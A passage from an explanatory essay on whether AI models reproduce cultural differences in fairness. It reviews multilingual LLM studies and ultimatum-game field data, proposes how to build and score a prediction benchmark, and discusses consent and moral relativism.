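A model that scores 0.9 for one country and 0.7 for another has an unevenness of 0.125 (0.1 ÷ 0.8). A second model that scores 0.6 for both has an unevenness of zero, although it is less accurate for both countries. Jian and colleagues therefore report accuracy alongside evenness.

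The simulations were substantially uneven, with better results for richer and more technologically advanced countries. Asking in the native language generally improved accuracy, but how much depended on the model. Adding information to the prompt more often improved both accuracy and evenness. Extra training on text in a particular language helped the targeted groups unevenly, and training on people's preferences between answers did not systematically improve either measure.

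This evidence concerns general values and compares countries. If accuracy is lower for countries with less wealth and internet use, it might well be lower still for small-scale societies, but national scores can't confirm that.

### Dividing money in English and Korean

Only a few experiments have tested whether a model divides money differently when the language changes. In *Cross-Linguistic Moral Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), Jang, Jeong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash six choices between two divisions of money, taken from experiments that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin ran with people. The model chose for itself and one other person, 100 times in each language, and the sums were always in US dollars.

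Each pair of amounts in the table shows what the model would get, then what the other person would get. The next two columns show how many percentage points more or less often the model chose the first option than people did.

| First option | Second option | English, compared with people | Korean, compared with people | Gap between languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 / $400 | $400 / $750 | +23 | −13 | 36 |
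| $400 / $400 | $375 / $750 | +44 | +20 | 24 |
| $700 / $200 | $600 / $600 | +9 | +65 | 56 |
| $600 / $300 | $500 / $700 | +33 | +11 | 22 |
| $800 / $0 | $400 / $400 | +21 | +12 | 9 |
| $200 / $800 | $0 / $0 | – | – | 4 |

The largest gap is in the third row. In Korean, the model kept $700 and left the other person $200 in 92 percent of runs, although giving up $100 would have left both with $600. It made the same choice in 36 percent of runs in English, as did about 27 percent of people. In the last row, the model almost always took $200 in both languages rather than leave everyone with nothing, much as a responder might accept a low offer.

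Jang and colleagues describe the English answers as more egalitarian and the Korean ones as more self-interested, but their figures only partly support this. In the fourth and fifth rows, the model was more likely to keep the larger sum for itself in English than in Korean. They also describe the fifth row as a preference for equality over self-interest, but by their own formula the positive numbers mean that the model kept the whole $800 more often than people did.

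The researchers suggest that Koreans feel strong obligations within their own groups but treat strangers more competitively, or that Korean text online contains more talk of business and competition. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations. They also had no Korean participants, and their human figures come from one Western study, so the experiment can't show whether most Koreans would take the $700.

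When Jang and colleagues then added persona prompts describing people in ten fields, such as law, finance and engineering, the average gap between the languages fell from 25 points to 9. But in the third choice, the model now kept the $700 in about 84 percent of English runs and 77 percent of Korean ones. The two languages came closer mainly because the English answers moved much further from what people had chosen, a change that a developer who checked only for consistency would count as an improvement.

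### Nine languages and a sibling's inheritance

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, found much smaller differences with more models and languages. He had six models rate how acceptable various actions were, from one to five, in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali. He suspected that languages reflect the institutions their speakers live with. People used to corrupt officials, for example, might write about bribes more forgivingly, and a model might learn this from their writing.

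For comparison, he included stories in which institutions didn't matter, some of them about fair division. In one, a sibling handling a parent's estate quietly takes about twice as much as each of the other two siblings. In another, a colleague quietly takes slightly more than an equal share of a team bonus.

In the first of two preregistered studies, language accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in ratings. For the average story, ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points across languages, whether or not institutions mattered to the story. The differences between languages were not statistically significantly larger when their speakers' countries had less similar institutions.

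The first study found nothing on its first three hypotheses, though Powdthavee describes it as finding nothing on all five. He didn't carry out the planned test of the fourth because the AI models that classified the reasoning disagreed too often. The fifth was an exploratory comparison, which showed that in Mandarin, DeepSeek judged the stories about institutions more harshly than four Western models did (an average of 2.36 compared with 2.84) and the interpersonal stories more leniently (2.12 compared with 1.79).

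The second study used stories that left unclear whether official channels would work, because explicit mentions of corruption might have prompted the same disapproval in every language. Ratings of these vaguer stories varied more between languages than ratings of the interpersonal stories. But the main planned comparison, between vague and explicit versions, was not statistically significant. Differences between languages corresponded to differences in institutions only after Powdthavee excluded Chinese, a decision he made after seeing the results.

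In one of the vaguer stories, which concerns merit, a manager hires a relative over a better-qualified candidate. The models' ratings barely differed between languages, with a standard deviation of 0.04 points. The models may apply one standard everywhere, but it is unknown whether speakers of these languages agree as closely, because Powdthavee compared the ratings with measures of corruption, law and press freedom, not with people's own ratings.

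The inheritance and bonus stories are also poor tests of what share is fair, because both involve secrecy. An egalitarian and a meritocrat could both condemn a sibling who hides what they took. The Korean experiment forced the model to choose between conflicting aims. When a model is nearly indifferent between two options, a slight shift can reverse most of its choices, while the same shift might move the average on a five-point scale by only a fraction of a point. This may partly explain why the Korean experiment found a 56-point gap and the stories showed almost none.

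### Why an answer may change without following the speakers' norms

Canadians and Americans mostly share a language, yet Canadian spectators were far less willing than American ones to let a lottery winner keep more than the loser. A model that adjusted only to the language of the question would give both the same answer. It would also fail to distinguish Spanish speakers in Madrid from those in Mexico City, or from a Machiguenga villager who asks in Spanish.

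Translation can change the task even when the language matches the population well. The English prompt in the Korean experiment introduced each choice as a "distributive justice scenario", a phrase found mostly in philosophy and economics. Its Korean equivalent may appear in different kinds of writing and evoke different arguments. Gemini produced the translations, and five runs of the same model checked them, so the checks may have missed errors that the model is prone to make.

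Models also have much less text to learn from in most languages than in English. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that English makes up 80 to 90 percent of training data. When a language has little text, a model may fall back on patterns from English or rely heavily on whatever is online in that language. If that is mostly business news, the model's answers about sharing may sound commercial even if the language's speakers share generously.

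A question in Korean may also act as an unstated persona prompt, so that the model answers as it expects a Korean would. The result would then depend on the same estimates of other peoples that Zewail and colleagues found unreliable. But changing the language doesn't always change the persona much. Powdthavee cites Haslett and colleagues (2025), who found that leading models, including Chinese ones, expressed values closer to those of Western populations than to those of Chinese people, even when prompted in Mandarin.

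The language a model reasons in also matters, since a model can receive a question in Korean and work out its answer in English. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varies the two separately. If a model divided money differently only when its reasoning language changed, a misleading translation of the question would probably not be the cause.

Researchers need speakers' own answers to tell whether a model's answers change between languages in the same way people's do. *Multilingual Trolley Problems for Language Models* compared models with people on whom to save in an accident, using more than 100 languages and a collection of 40 million human judgments. English and Korean were among the languages in which models matched people best. That result doesn't show that Gemini's answers in Korean about sharing money match Korean speakers' answers, because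 whom to save and how to share are different questions.

*Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's civic and moral judgments in several languages with national surveys. The model's answers varied with the language but did not preserve the real differences between countries, and they matched the surveys best for WEIRD countries. Judgments about personal life and bioethics clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries, while attitudes to political violence became more spread out. Because the distortion depended on the subject, an error measured on one moral question can't be assumed to apply to the division of money.

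## How could the field data be turned into a test of AI?

No published benchmark appears to score AI models against the game results from small-scale societies. In the closest work, González Bonorino and colleagues simulated six peoples but compared their agents with real players only in general terms. A benchmark needs fixed questions, human answers and a scoring rule, so that anyone can test a new model and get a comparable score.

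Several benchmarks test AI models against other human data. Raad Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* uses published averages, mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. He points out that a model could match all of them and still match only "a narrow slice of humanity". *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025) tests whether models can predict how people weigh their own interests against someone else's. GPT-4 and GPT-4o correctly predicted that some people are selfish, some dislike inequality and some are fully altruistic, but they underestimated selfishness and overestimated altruism.

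*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these benchmarks. It combines 20 datasets, including economic games and surveys, with participants from more than 130 countries. The best of 45 models scored 40.8 out of 100, and ten scored worse than if they had rated every answer equally likely. The benchmark includes only datasets with large numbers of participants, so field samples of 10 to 117 pairs would hardly qualify.

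A test based on the field data would therefore have to be built from scratch. Nobody has tried the design proposed below.

### Prediction, judgment or advice

A test should ask the model to predict what a given group of people did, because that is the only kind of question the field data can answer. The prompt should state that the task is prediction. Otherwise, a model may give "half" as the fair division even if it could have correctly predicted that Machiguenga players offered less.

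Researchers could still compare a model's own choices with the data to see which group it behaves like, but a resemblance is easy to misread. A model that gives away 47 percent in the dictator game matches adults in rural Missouri and the Sanquianga fishers of Colombia equally well. People's ratings of what is appropriate would be a better standard for a model's judgments than their offers, because the games may not measure views of fairness at all.

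Advice needs a different score. If the person wants to earn as much money as possible, the score can be the average earnings from the recommended offer divided by the average earnings from the best possible offer. In the Tsimane village of Cosincho, the best offer would have earned about 87 percent of the stake. An offer of 20 percent would have earned 80 percent of the stake, so advice to make that offer would score 0.92. An even split could have earned at most 50 percent, so advice to split evenly would score at most 0.57.

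If a person has other aims, researchers would have to find out what people want from a model that acts for them. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) approaches that question by collecting norms for the dictator and ultimatum games, and field researchers could do the same.

### Describing the game

A model can predict what players did only if the prompt describes the conditions they faced. The prompt should name the people, the place and the year, and explain that the players were anonymous, played once and received real money. It should also give the stake used at that site. González Bonorino and colleagues told every agent that the stake was one day's wages, but Henrich and colleagues list stakes of 2.3 days' wages for the Machiguenga, three for the Hadza and eight for the Torguud and Kazakhs.

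The second field project is easier to reproduce because all the sites used the same protocol. Henrich and his co-authors sampled adults at random and paid everyone a show-up fee equal to 20 percent of the stake. Translators put each script into the local language, and the scripts were then translated back to find mistakes. The prompt should mention the show-up fee, because irrelevant earnings changed the offers of most models that Polachek and colleagues tested.

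Players heard these instructions in person, many of them in languages with very little written text. If a model were asked the questions in the same languages, its answers would depend on its command of the language as well as its knowledge of the people. Hu and colleagues used English throughout their benchmark for this reason. A prediction test could do the same, provided the prompt includes the name of the language the players heard.

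Some results need a caveat or should be left out. For example, the refusals in Lamalera were responses to invented offers, so they shouldn't be in the same test as refusals from other societies. The designer should publish the human figures in a data file that gives the source, sample size and procedure for each number. Such figures can be miscopied. Bin Tareaf found that he had copied two cells of one published distribution incorrectly.

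### Asking for a whole distribution

The model should estimate how many of 100 Hadza players would offer nothing, how many would offer 10 percent, and so on up to the whole stake. Asking only for the typical offer would leave out how much the offers varied. The model should separately estimate how many responders would accept each offer.

The alternative is to have the model play a Hadza person 100 times and count its choices, but 100 runs of one model are not equivalent to a sample of 100 people. Hu and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions predict better when they state percentages than when researchers read off the probabilities they assign to each answer. The same training improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where people are divided. The Hadza split between low offers and even ones, so this training may worsen predictions about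 them.

Predicting the distribution of choices in a whole community is more sensible than predicting each player separately. Han and colleagues tried something like individual prediction when they paired every model run with one of 150 people and gave it the same ten questions in the same order. But most published field results are averages, and in the second project, age, wealth and the other recorded traits explained little of the variation between players.

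Each question should appear in several wordings, with the options in different orders. In Bin Tareaf's benchmark, changes that only rearranged the same information significantly altered models' behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Repeating an identical prompt is less useful. Han and colleagues set most of their models to give the same answer every time, so the uncertainty they reported came from the choice of questions and participants.

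The test should include both the dictator game and the ultimatum game, because the difference between their results can be tested as a separate prediction. That difference is wide among students but nearly disappeared in the second field project, so a model that learned about people from student experiments would probably overestimate it.

### Four ways to score a prediction

The simplest score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the model's misses. If *p* is the predicted average offer in a society, *a* is the actual average and there are *n* societies, then

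mean absolute error = (1/*n*) × Σ|*p* − *a*|

where Σ means adding up over the societies. A model that predicts 30 percent for one people who offered 40, and 50 for another who offered 44, has errors of 10 and 6 and a mean absolute error of 8 points.

This score uses only averages, so a second score has to compare distributions. One common choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual share of people choosing each option. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Another is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points by which the predicted offers would have to move to reproduce the real ones. For offers in steps of 10 percent, it is

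*W* = 10 × Σ|*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

where *F*(*x*) is the share of people who offered *x* or less, *G*(*x*) is the predicted share, and the sum runs over all the steps.

Suppose half of a people offer 20 percent and half offer 50. The table scores three predictions.

| Prediction | Error in the average | Wasserstein distance | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone offers 40% | 5 | 15 | 1 |
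| Half offer 10%, half offer 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Half offer 50%, half offer everything | 40 | 40 | 0.5 |

The error in the average can't distinguish the first two predictions, although the second is clearly better. Total variation can't distinguish the second from the third, because it counts a miss of 10 points the same as a miss of 80. The Wasserstein distance ranks all three sensibly, so it is the best main score for offers.

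Hu and colleagues use total variation because many of their questions have answers with no natural order. Their score for a prediction *Q*, when the real distribution is *P* and *U* gives every option the same share, is

*S* = 100 × (1 − TVD(*P*, *Q*) / TVD(*P*, *U*))

(In practice they replace the bottom part with its average over a dataset.) With 11 possible offers, the first prediction in the table would score −22 and the other two 39. A score of zero means the prediction is no better than spreading the players evenly over every offer from nothing to the whole stake. That baseline is too easy to beat here, since anyone who has heard of the ultimatum game knows that few people offer the whole stake.

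A third score is the correlation between predicted and actual averages across societies, which shows whether the model predicts higher offers for the societies that offer more. But a model that predicted 15 points too much for every society would still have a perfect correlation of 1, and the correlation is undefined for a model that gives the same answer everywhere. Any report of the correlation should therefore always include the size of the errors.

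The fourth score measures whether predicted gifts rise with market integration as real gifts do. The researcher fits a straight line relating the model's predicted dictator gifts to the share of food each community buys, then compares its slope with the slope for real gifts. Henrich and his co-authors estimated that real gifts rise by about 1.7 points for every 10-point increase in the share of food bought, after adjusting for other characteristics.

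A model could reproduce this slope from one memorized sentence in the article's summary, so the exceptions are a harder test. The Hadza buy no food and gave 26 percent, while people in rural Missouri buy all their food and gave 47 percent. A straight line between those two points predicts that the Au would give about 26 percent, but they gave 41 percent. If a model predicted that without having been given the result, its prediction would reflect information about New Guinea that the general rule leaves out.

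Researchers can score an AI's predictions of refusals by comparing the predicted and actual shares of responders who accept each offer. For offers of nothing, 10 percent and 20 percent, the Tsimane agent built by González Bonorino and colleagues missed the real acceptance rates in Cosincho by an average of 60 percentage points. Predicting that every responder would accept every offer would have missed by an average of 22 points.

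### What a model can score without knowing anything

The next table applies the first score to the average ultimatum offers that Henrich and colleagues published for all 15 societies in the first project. "Always 50%" and "always 40%" stand for models that give the same answer for every society. The last column uses the researchers' equation, which predicts offers from the market index and payoffs to cooperation.

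| Society | Pairs | Average offer | Miss by "always 50%" | Miss by "always 40%" | Miss by the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | 19 | 57 | 7 | 17 | 5.4 |
| Aché | 51 | 48 | 2 | 8 | 3.3 |
| Shona | 117 | 44 | 6 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Orma | 56 | 44 | 6 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Au | 30 | 43 | 7 | 3 | 4.9 |
| Achuar | 14 | 43 | 7 | 3 | 11.8 |
| Sangu | 40 | 41 | 9 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Gnau | 25 | 38 | 12 | 2 | 0.4 |
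| Tsimane | 70 | 37 | 13 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Kazakh | 10 | 36 | 14 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Torguud | 10 | 35 | 15 | 5 | 6.1 |
| Mapuche | 31 | 34 | 16 | 6 | 1.1 |
| Hadza | 55 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 3.0 |
| Machiguenga | 21 | 26 | 24 | 14 | 7.6 |
| Quichua | 15 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 5.6 |
| **Average miss** | | | **12.0** | **6.4** | **4.7** |

Switching from 50 to 40 percent nearly halves the error, although neither answer contains information about any society. A developer could make that change and claim that the model is now twice as accurate about non-WEIRD populations, having taught it only that people offer a bit less than half. Almost a fifth of the remaining error comes from Lamalera, where players were dividing cigarettes.

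A prediction of 40 percent could have been made without seeing the field results, because student averages of 40 to 45 percent were common knowledge before the field project began. Predicting each society from the average of the other fourteen is about as accurate, with an average miss of 6.8 points.

The equation uses rankings by people who had lived in these societies, and it was fitted to these same offers, yet it still misses by 4.7 points. That is less than two points better than always predicting 40%. An AI model would be doing remarkably well if it missed by 4 points, and only about as well as a constant prediction if it missed by 6.

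Scores should therefore be stated relative to a baseline that is hard to beat:

skill = 1 − (model's average miss / baseline's average miss)

With "always 40%" as the baseline, the equation has a skill of 0.27 and "always 50%" has a skill of −0.88. For distributions, the baseline should be the pooled offers from all the other societies.

The agents made by González Bonorino and colleagues show why a baseline matters. For the five of their peoples with field data, the average offers that the agents approved missed the real averages by about 19 points, while guessing 40% every time missed by 7. The correlation between the agents' averages and the real ones is about −0.1. These figures shouldn't be taken too literally, because approved offers are only roughly comparable with real ones, but a test with a baseline would have ruled out calling the resemblance a validation.

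An average error can also hide one very bad prediction. To account for this, Jian and colleagues multiplied a model's average error by a measure of how unevenly its accuracy is spread across countries, then took the square root. With only 15 societies, it is easier to list the error for each, as in the table, so readers can see which societies the model gets wrong.

### What ten pairs can show

The human averages are uncertain. Suppose that offers within a society have a standard deviation of 15 points, as they would if half the players offered 20 percent and half offered 50. For the ten Kazakh pairs, the standard error of the average is 15/√10, or 4.7 points. Multiplying by 2.26, the usual factor for a sample of ten, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 points either way. The measured average was 36 percent, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 47 percent.

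The data can't rule out a model's prediction of 26 for the Kazakhs, which would make them look like the Machiguenga, or a prediction of 46, which would make them look like students. For the 70 Tsimane pairs, the same calculation gives an interval of less than 4 points either way, although averages from different Tsimane villages and years differ by much more than that.

This limits every score. If all 15 societies had this spread of offers, a forecaster who knew each society's true average would still miss the measured averages by about 2.4 points. A forecaster who knew nothing about the societies and always guessed 40% would miss by 6.4 points, so perfect knowledge of the true averages would reduce the error by only about four points.

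The small samples also make it hard to show that a model matches people's offers. Bin Tareaf decided in advance to count a model as matching human ultimatum offers only if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero. With the same assumed spread, a society's field data would need to include at least 27 pairs to meet this standard, even if the prediction equaled the measured average exactly. Only eight of the 15 societies have that many.

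The first project's data on refusals are worse, and in most places too sparse to score. The Machiguenga, for example, refused one of ten offers at or below 20 percent, which is consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from almost zero to about 45 percent. The second project asked each responder about every possible offer, so a sample of 30 gives 30 answers about low offers instead of three or four.

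Recruiting more players would make each society's average more precise, but there would still be only 15 societies. With that many, if the observed correlation between predictions and results is 0.5, the plausible range for the true correlation is about −0.02 to 0.81, even if the averages are exact. Some of the societies, such as the Au and the Gnau, are also neighbours with much in common, so a model that predicts one correctly may predict the other correctly for the same reason. Adding the new populations from the second project helps, although the two projects used different protocols.

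### Results the models may have read

The Machiguenga average of 26 percent has been in print since 2000, and textbooks and popular articles repeat it. A model that predicts that figure may simply have memorized it. The test would then measure recall of famous results, which has some value but is weak evidence of how the model will do with a people nobody has studied.

Changing the rules of the game can show whether a model is relying on memory. Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 of 100 points whenever they refused, and showed them a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50. One model, Qwen3-32B, refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though refusing would have earned it 40 points. Its cut-off was close to the level below which people are usually said to refuse in the ordinary game, which suggests that it was following the literature instead of the payoffs. Asking models whether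 they recognized the experiment didn't help, because their answers didn't predict their behavior.

This trick works because the right answer to the altered game can be calculated. In a prediction test, a model that still predicts 26 percent for the Machiguenga when refusal pays well is probably relying on memory. But its prediction can't be scored for accuracy, because nobody knows what the Machiguenga would have offered in the altered game.

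The researcher can also describe a people's livelihood, trade and customs without naming them, and compare the AI's predictions with those it makes when given the name. A large drop in accuracy without the name suggests that the predictions depended on it. This isn't proof, because a name also brings to mind real knowledge that a short description omits. A good description may also be recognizable anyway, since few villages in Indonesia, for example, hunt whales and have a designated person cut up the catch.

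Mistakes in the literature can also help show whether a model is copying published figures. González Bonorino and colleagues seem to have swapped the ultimatum and dictator results for the Orma, giving ultimatum offers as 31 percent instead of 44. A model that confidently predicts 31 percent may well have copied their figure. One such match could be a coincidence, but several would be hard to explain without copying.

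The model may have read about all 15 societies during training, so keeping some of them out of the prompt does not solve the problem. Only results that didn't exist when the model was trained are safe. In the cleanest test, researchers would choose new communities, record the models' predictions in a dated public archive, and then run the games. They should deposit the prompts, baselines and scoring rule at the same time, so that they can't later choose whichever score looks best. Bin Tareaf did this for his benchmark and began his first run about three hours later.

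Results are no longer new once they are published, so the researchers could release half of the communities' results as practice material and keep the other half private for testing later models. Outsiders could not check the private half, so an independent group would have to hold it.

### Old results and changed communities

Most of the first project's games took place in the late 1990s, and the second project's fieldwork was in 2003 and 2004. Life in these places may have changed since then. Tsimane families, for example, may now buy much more of their food. The results can still test whether a model predicts what people did at the time, so the prompt has to give the year. They can't show whether it gives good answers about people living in the same places today.

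Returning to the same places would help with both problems. The new results would not be in the training data, and the researchers could check whether models predict both the level of offers and how it has changed. If a community that once bought a tenth of its food now buys half, the norm account predicts higher offers. A model that only repeats the old average would miss any increase.

A useful new round would need larger samples. With the same spread of offers as before, 100 proposers in a community would narrow the confidence interval to about 3 points either way. Some communities have fewer than 100 adults, though, and every proposer needs a responder, so several neighbouring villages would often have to take part. Including them would also show how much villages differ.

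### Who decides how the results are used

The people who played these games agreed to take part in an anthropologist's research, but they couldn't have agreed to help test chatbots, which didn't exist yet. Using published averages probably needs no one's permission, and the harm to any one player is small. Individual records are different, because in a place like Cosincho, which had 215 residents, a file listing each player's age, sex, schooling and offer could easily identify people to their neighbours.

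Hu and colleagues used datasets whose licences allow redistribution, and they tell users to consult the original terms as well. But a licence doesn't settle whether the data should be used, because it covers only what the owner permits, and the owner is usually a researcher or an archive. Under the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, Indigenous peoples should have authority over data about them and benefit from its use.

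The benefit here is not obvious, and there are possible harms. The games reminded some Tsimane of river merchants, who would find it very useful to have a model that accurately predicts the lowest offer people in a village will accept. A leaderboard that represented the Hadza only as "26 percent" could also spread the idea that they are stingy, when they share meat throughout the camp.

For new fieldwork, researchers can ask for consent beforehand. They could explain to a village meeting what an AI model is, what the results would be used for and who would see them, and then ask each player separately. Communities might agree to the publication of averages but not individual choices, or want a say each time a new company asks for access. For the old data, the researchers who ran the games could ask the communities they still work with. Some of the original players have died and some villages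 have broken up, so the decision will sometimes fall to people who never played.

### The spectator data as an alternative

The 60-country spectator experiment avoids several of these difficulties. About 330 people in each country saw each condition, so the share choosing an equal split is known to within about 5 percentage points. With 60 countries, an observed correlation of 0.5 means the true correlation is plausibly between 0.28 and 0.67, a much narrower range than with 15 societies. Participants in every country chose from the same three options, and a model can be given exactly the same question.

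The spectator experiment also suits questions about a model's own judgment, since neither a spectator nor a model has money at stake. The model would divide the $6 once when told that a lottery picked the winner and once when told that the winner had performed better. Researchers could then compare its two answers with those of spectators in Norway, the United States, China and elsewhere. If the model splits a lottery prize equally but gives the better worker more, it is closer to Norwegian spectators than to Chinese ones, though the comparison would not show whether it ought to be.

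To pass a prediction test on these data, an AI should have to beat a model that gives every country the world average and another that uses only income per person. The AI may also have seen the country rankings in training, because they have been available in a presentation since 2020. National samples include almost no one from the small-scale societies that make the game results so valuable.

The best material for a test might therefore come from running the spectator experiment in the societies where the games were played. Tsimane or Hadza adults would divide money between two other people, once after a lottery, once after a difference in work, and perhaps once more when one of the two is in greater need. The results would not be in any existing model's training data, and they would reflect what people there think is fair better than another round of anonymous offers would.

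## Does agreement with local norms make a judgment right?

If researchers ran the spectator experiment among the Tsimane and the Hadza, and an AI model predicted every answer, its predictions would be a good account of what people there consider fair. The predictions would not show whether those people are right, or whether the model should recommend what they would choose.

Three claims are easy to confuse: that people in a certain place divide money in a certain way, that they think this division is fair, and that it is fair. Neither of the last two follows from the one before it.

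The Machiguenga offered about a quarter on average and accepted nearly every offer, but this doesn't show that they thought a quarter was fair. Responders seemed to attribute their role to bad luck. Someone who loses a coin toss usually accepts the result too, without necessarily thinking they deserve less than the winner. The few proposers who did talk about fairness had offered half, and their view may not have been typical of the village. We don't know what most people in Camisea thought a fair offer would be, or whether they had a view at all.

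Henrich concluded from the game results that notions of what is fair, or of what deserves punishment, vary between cultures. He explained this as meaning that people behave differently because they grew up in different places. His results support this claim about behaviour much better than the claim about notions of fairness.

Now suppose every adult in Camisea did sincerely believe a quarter was fair. A villager's complaint that "our custom is unfair" would still make sense, and her neighbours could answer it only by giving reasons, not by pointing out that everyone else disagreed. If local agreement were enough to make the custom fair, her complaint would be nonsense, like a claim to have met a married bachelor.

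### Averages, majorities and consensus

An AI developer who uses a worldwide average to avoid local disagreements may end up with a position that nobody holds. If half the world's spectators left a lottery winner with all $6 and the other half split the money equally, the average would give the winner $4.50 and the loser $1.50, a split that no one chose.

The developer would also have to decide how much each population counts. If every person counts equally, the Tsimane have almost no influence beside China's 1.4 billion people. If every society counts equally, one Tsimane has as much influence as about 70,000 Chinese people. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, asks whether language models could judge more impartially than people do. He considers giving extra weight to vulnerable or historically excluded groups, or to experts, and argues that no choice of weights is neutral. The developer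 would therefore need a view about fairness between peoples before calculating an average meant to show what fairness is.

A majority view is at least one that people actually hold. But as Neuman points out, most people might support a discriminatory policy, and their support would not make it just. And when the majority is only 55 percent, nearly half the population disagrees.

Consensus is a stricter standard than agreement with local norms. *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Konow, 2006) describes it as "a high level of agreement about what is right". The field games can't establish such a consensus about fair shares, because they record what people did with money they could keep. Spectators' choices are closer to judgments of what is right, but spectators in different countries disagree too much about luck for their choices to count as a worldwide consensus.

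Konow also wants the people who agree to be impartial and well informed. Spectators who know only that one worker won $6 might all let her keep it, then change their minds when they learn that the other worker has a sick child. Their earlier agreement would have depended on not knowing something they considered important.

### Should theories of fairness fit people's intuitions?

Some economists use people's judgments to test theories of justice. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On dividing justly*, compared several rules for dividing goods with experimental data on what people considered ethical. The rules included maximizing total welfare and making the worst-off person as well off as possible. They also studied how much differences in needs, tastes and beliefs could account for an unequal division.

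*Judgments of Distributive Justice* describes a similar survey, in which people divide 12 grapefruit between Jones and Smith as justly as they can. It examines the proportionality rule, which the sociologist George Homans stated in 1961:

*P*₁/*P*₂ = *R*₁/*R*₂

*R* is what each person receives, and *P* is how each ranks on the standard used to compare them. If the standard is need, and Smith needs twice as many grapefruit as Jones, Smith gets eight and Jones gets four. The arithmetic would be the same if Smith liked grapefruit twice as much. Many people would find that a weaker reason to give him more, but the formula doesn't determine which standard to use. Asking people about both cases can at least show which differences they accept as reasons.

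In *Which Is the Fairest One of All?*, Konow (2003) judges theories of justice by how accurately they describe real people's impartial preferences. He proposes a theory that combines equality and need, total welfare, and what people deserve, and that adjusts for context. These considerations sometimes conflict, which may be why simpler theories fit some cases well and others badly.

The best argument for this approach is that every theory of justice relies on intuitions somewhere. If a theory implied that Smith should starve so that Jones could have a thirteenth grapefruit, most people would rightly reject it. One objection is that people once widely accepted slavery, so a theory that fitted their intuitions perfectly would have been badly wrong. Defenders can reply that those intuitions were neither impartial nor well informed. That is a good reply, but it requires an independent way to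 decide which intuitions to discount, so defenders who use it are no longer relying on agreement alone.

A more modest position is that shared intuitions are evidence about fairness, but other evidence can outweigh them. If informed spectators in dozens of societies rejected an AI's way of dividing a bonus, its developer would have good reason to look for a mistake, although the spectators might be wrong.

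### Is fairness relative to local practice?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Machery, Kelly and Stich use the game results to argue against this view in *Moral realism and cross-cultural normative diversity*, a commentary on the first field project. They point out that some disagreements, such as whether the Earth is flat, disappear once everyone knows the facts. But there seems to be no rational way to settle a moral disagreement that would survive full information and careful reasoning. They conclude that in such cases there is no fact about who is right.

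Realists such as the philosopher Richard Boyd expected almost all moral disagreements to rest on disagreements about nonmoral facts. Machery and colleagues think the games are a counterexample. Players in different societies learned the same simple rules and had to show they understood them. Attitudes to risk and fear of refusal do not fully explain the differences in offers. The three philosophers therefore attribute the remaining differences to different views about how to share a windfall.

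In their reply to the commentaries, Henrich and colleagues agree. They expect cultural evolution to produce several stable moral systems, each of which seems sound to the people living under it. But they also give a reason to doubt the argument. They suggest that people who accept very low offers may have no norm that applies to the game, and so no reason to turn down free money. Offers also varied more within societies less integrated into markets, with a correlation of about −0.75. The researchers suggest that players there found it harder to connect the game with a familiar situation. If a Tsimane player has no view about how to share a researcher's money, they aren't disagreeing with a student who thinks half is required.

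*Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) points out that people may also share a principle but apply it in different circumstances. For example, someone might believe that you should not give people less than they can reasonably expect. An offer of a quarter of the money would disappoint most responders in Los Angeles but hardly anyone in Camisea. Two people who followed this principle in different places could therefore make very different offers without disagreeing about morality.

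Fitzpatrick's main reply is that realists don't claim that people's moral intuitions agree. Much psychological research suggests that most moral judgments are quick intuitions, shaped by norms people have picked up from those around them. Many realists claim only that people would come to agree through reflective equilibrium, a method of careful inquiry in which they adjust their judgments about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. Players in the field experiments had no chance to do anything like this. Fitzpatrick accepts that cultural differences may still be a problem for realism, but he argues that critics must do more to show that they are. His reply also makes realism hard to test, since nobody knows what the Machiguenga and the students would conclude after years of discussion.

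Machery and colleagues argue that some moral questions have no correct answer. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that an AI should copy local practice. If there is no fact about which split is fair, an AI that recommends a quarter in Camisea is no more correct than one that recommends half. A relativist, by contrast, thinks these questions do have correct answers, which local practice determines.

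The best argument for relativism is that customs determine what a division means to the people involved. In parts of New Guinea, large gifts create debts, so an AI that recommended giving away 70 percent there on the grounds that generosity is always kind would be giving ignorant advice. But someone who believes in universal standards can agree, because it may be wrong everywhere to burden people with debts they don't want, even if local custom determines which gifts have that effect.

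Relativists also have to say whose practice counts. If village practice determines what is fair, a Tsimane family's fair gift would rise from 28 to 51 percent when it moved from the least generous village to the most generous. A relativist might reply that the correct side of the road also changes at some borders. That comparison works for rules that mainly help people coordinate, but it is less convincing for rules that decide who ends up with less.

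### The human rights objection

In the World Values Survey, 91 percent of people in New Zealand answered that it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23 percent in Tajikistan. If local agreement made moral judgments right, an AI would be correct to tell a woman in Tajikistan that her husband may sometimes be justified in beating her. Most people who want AI to respect other cultures would not accept that.

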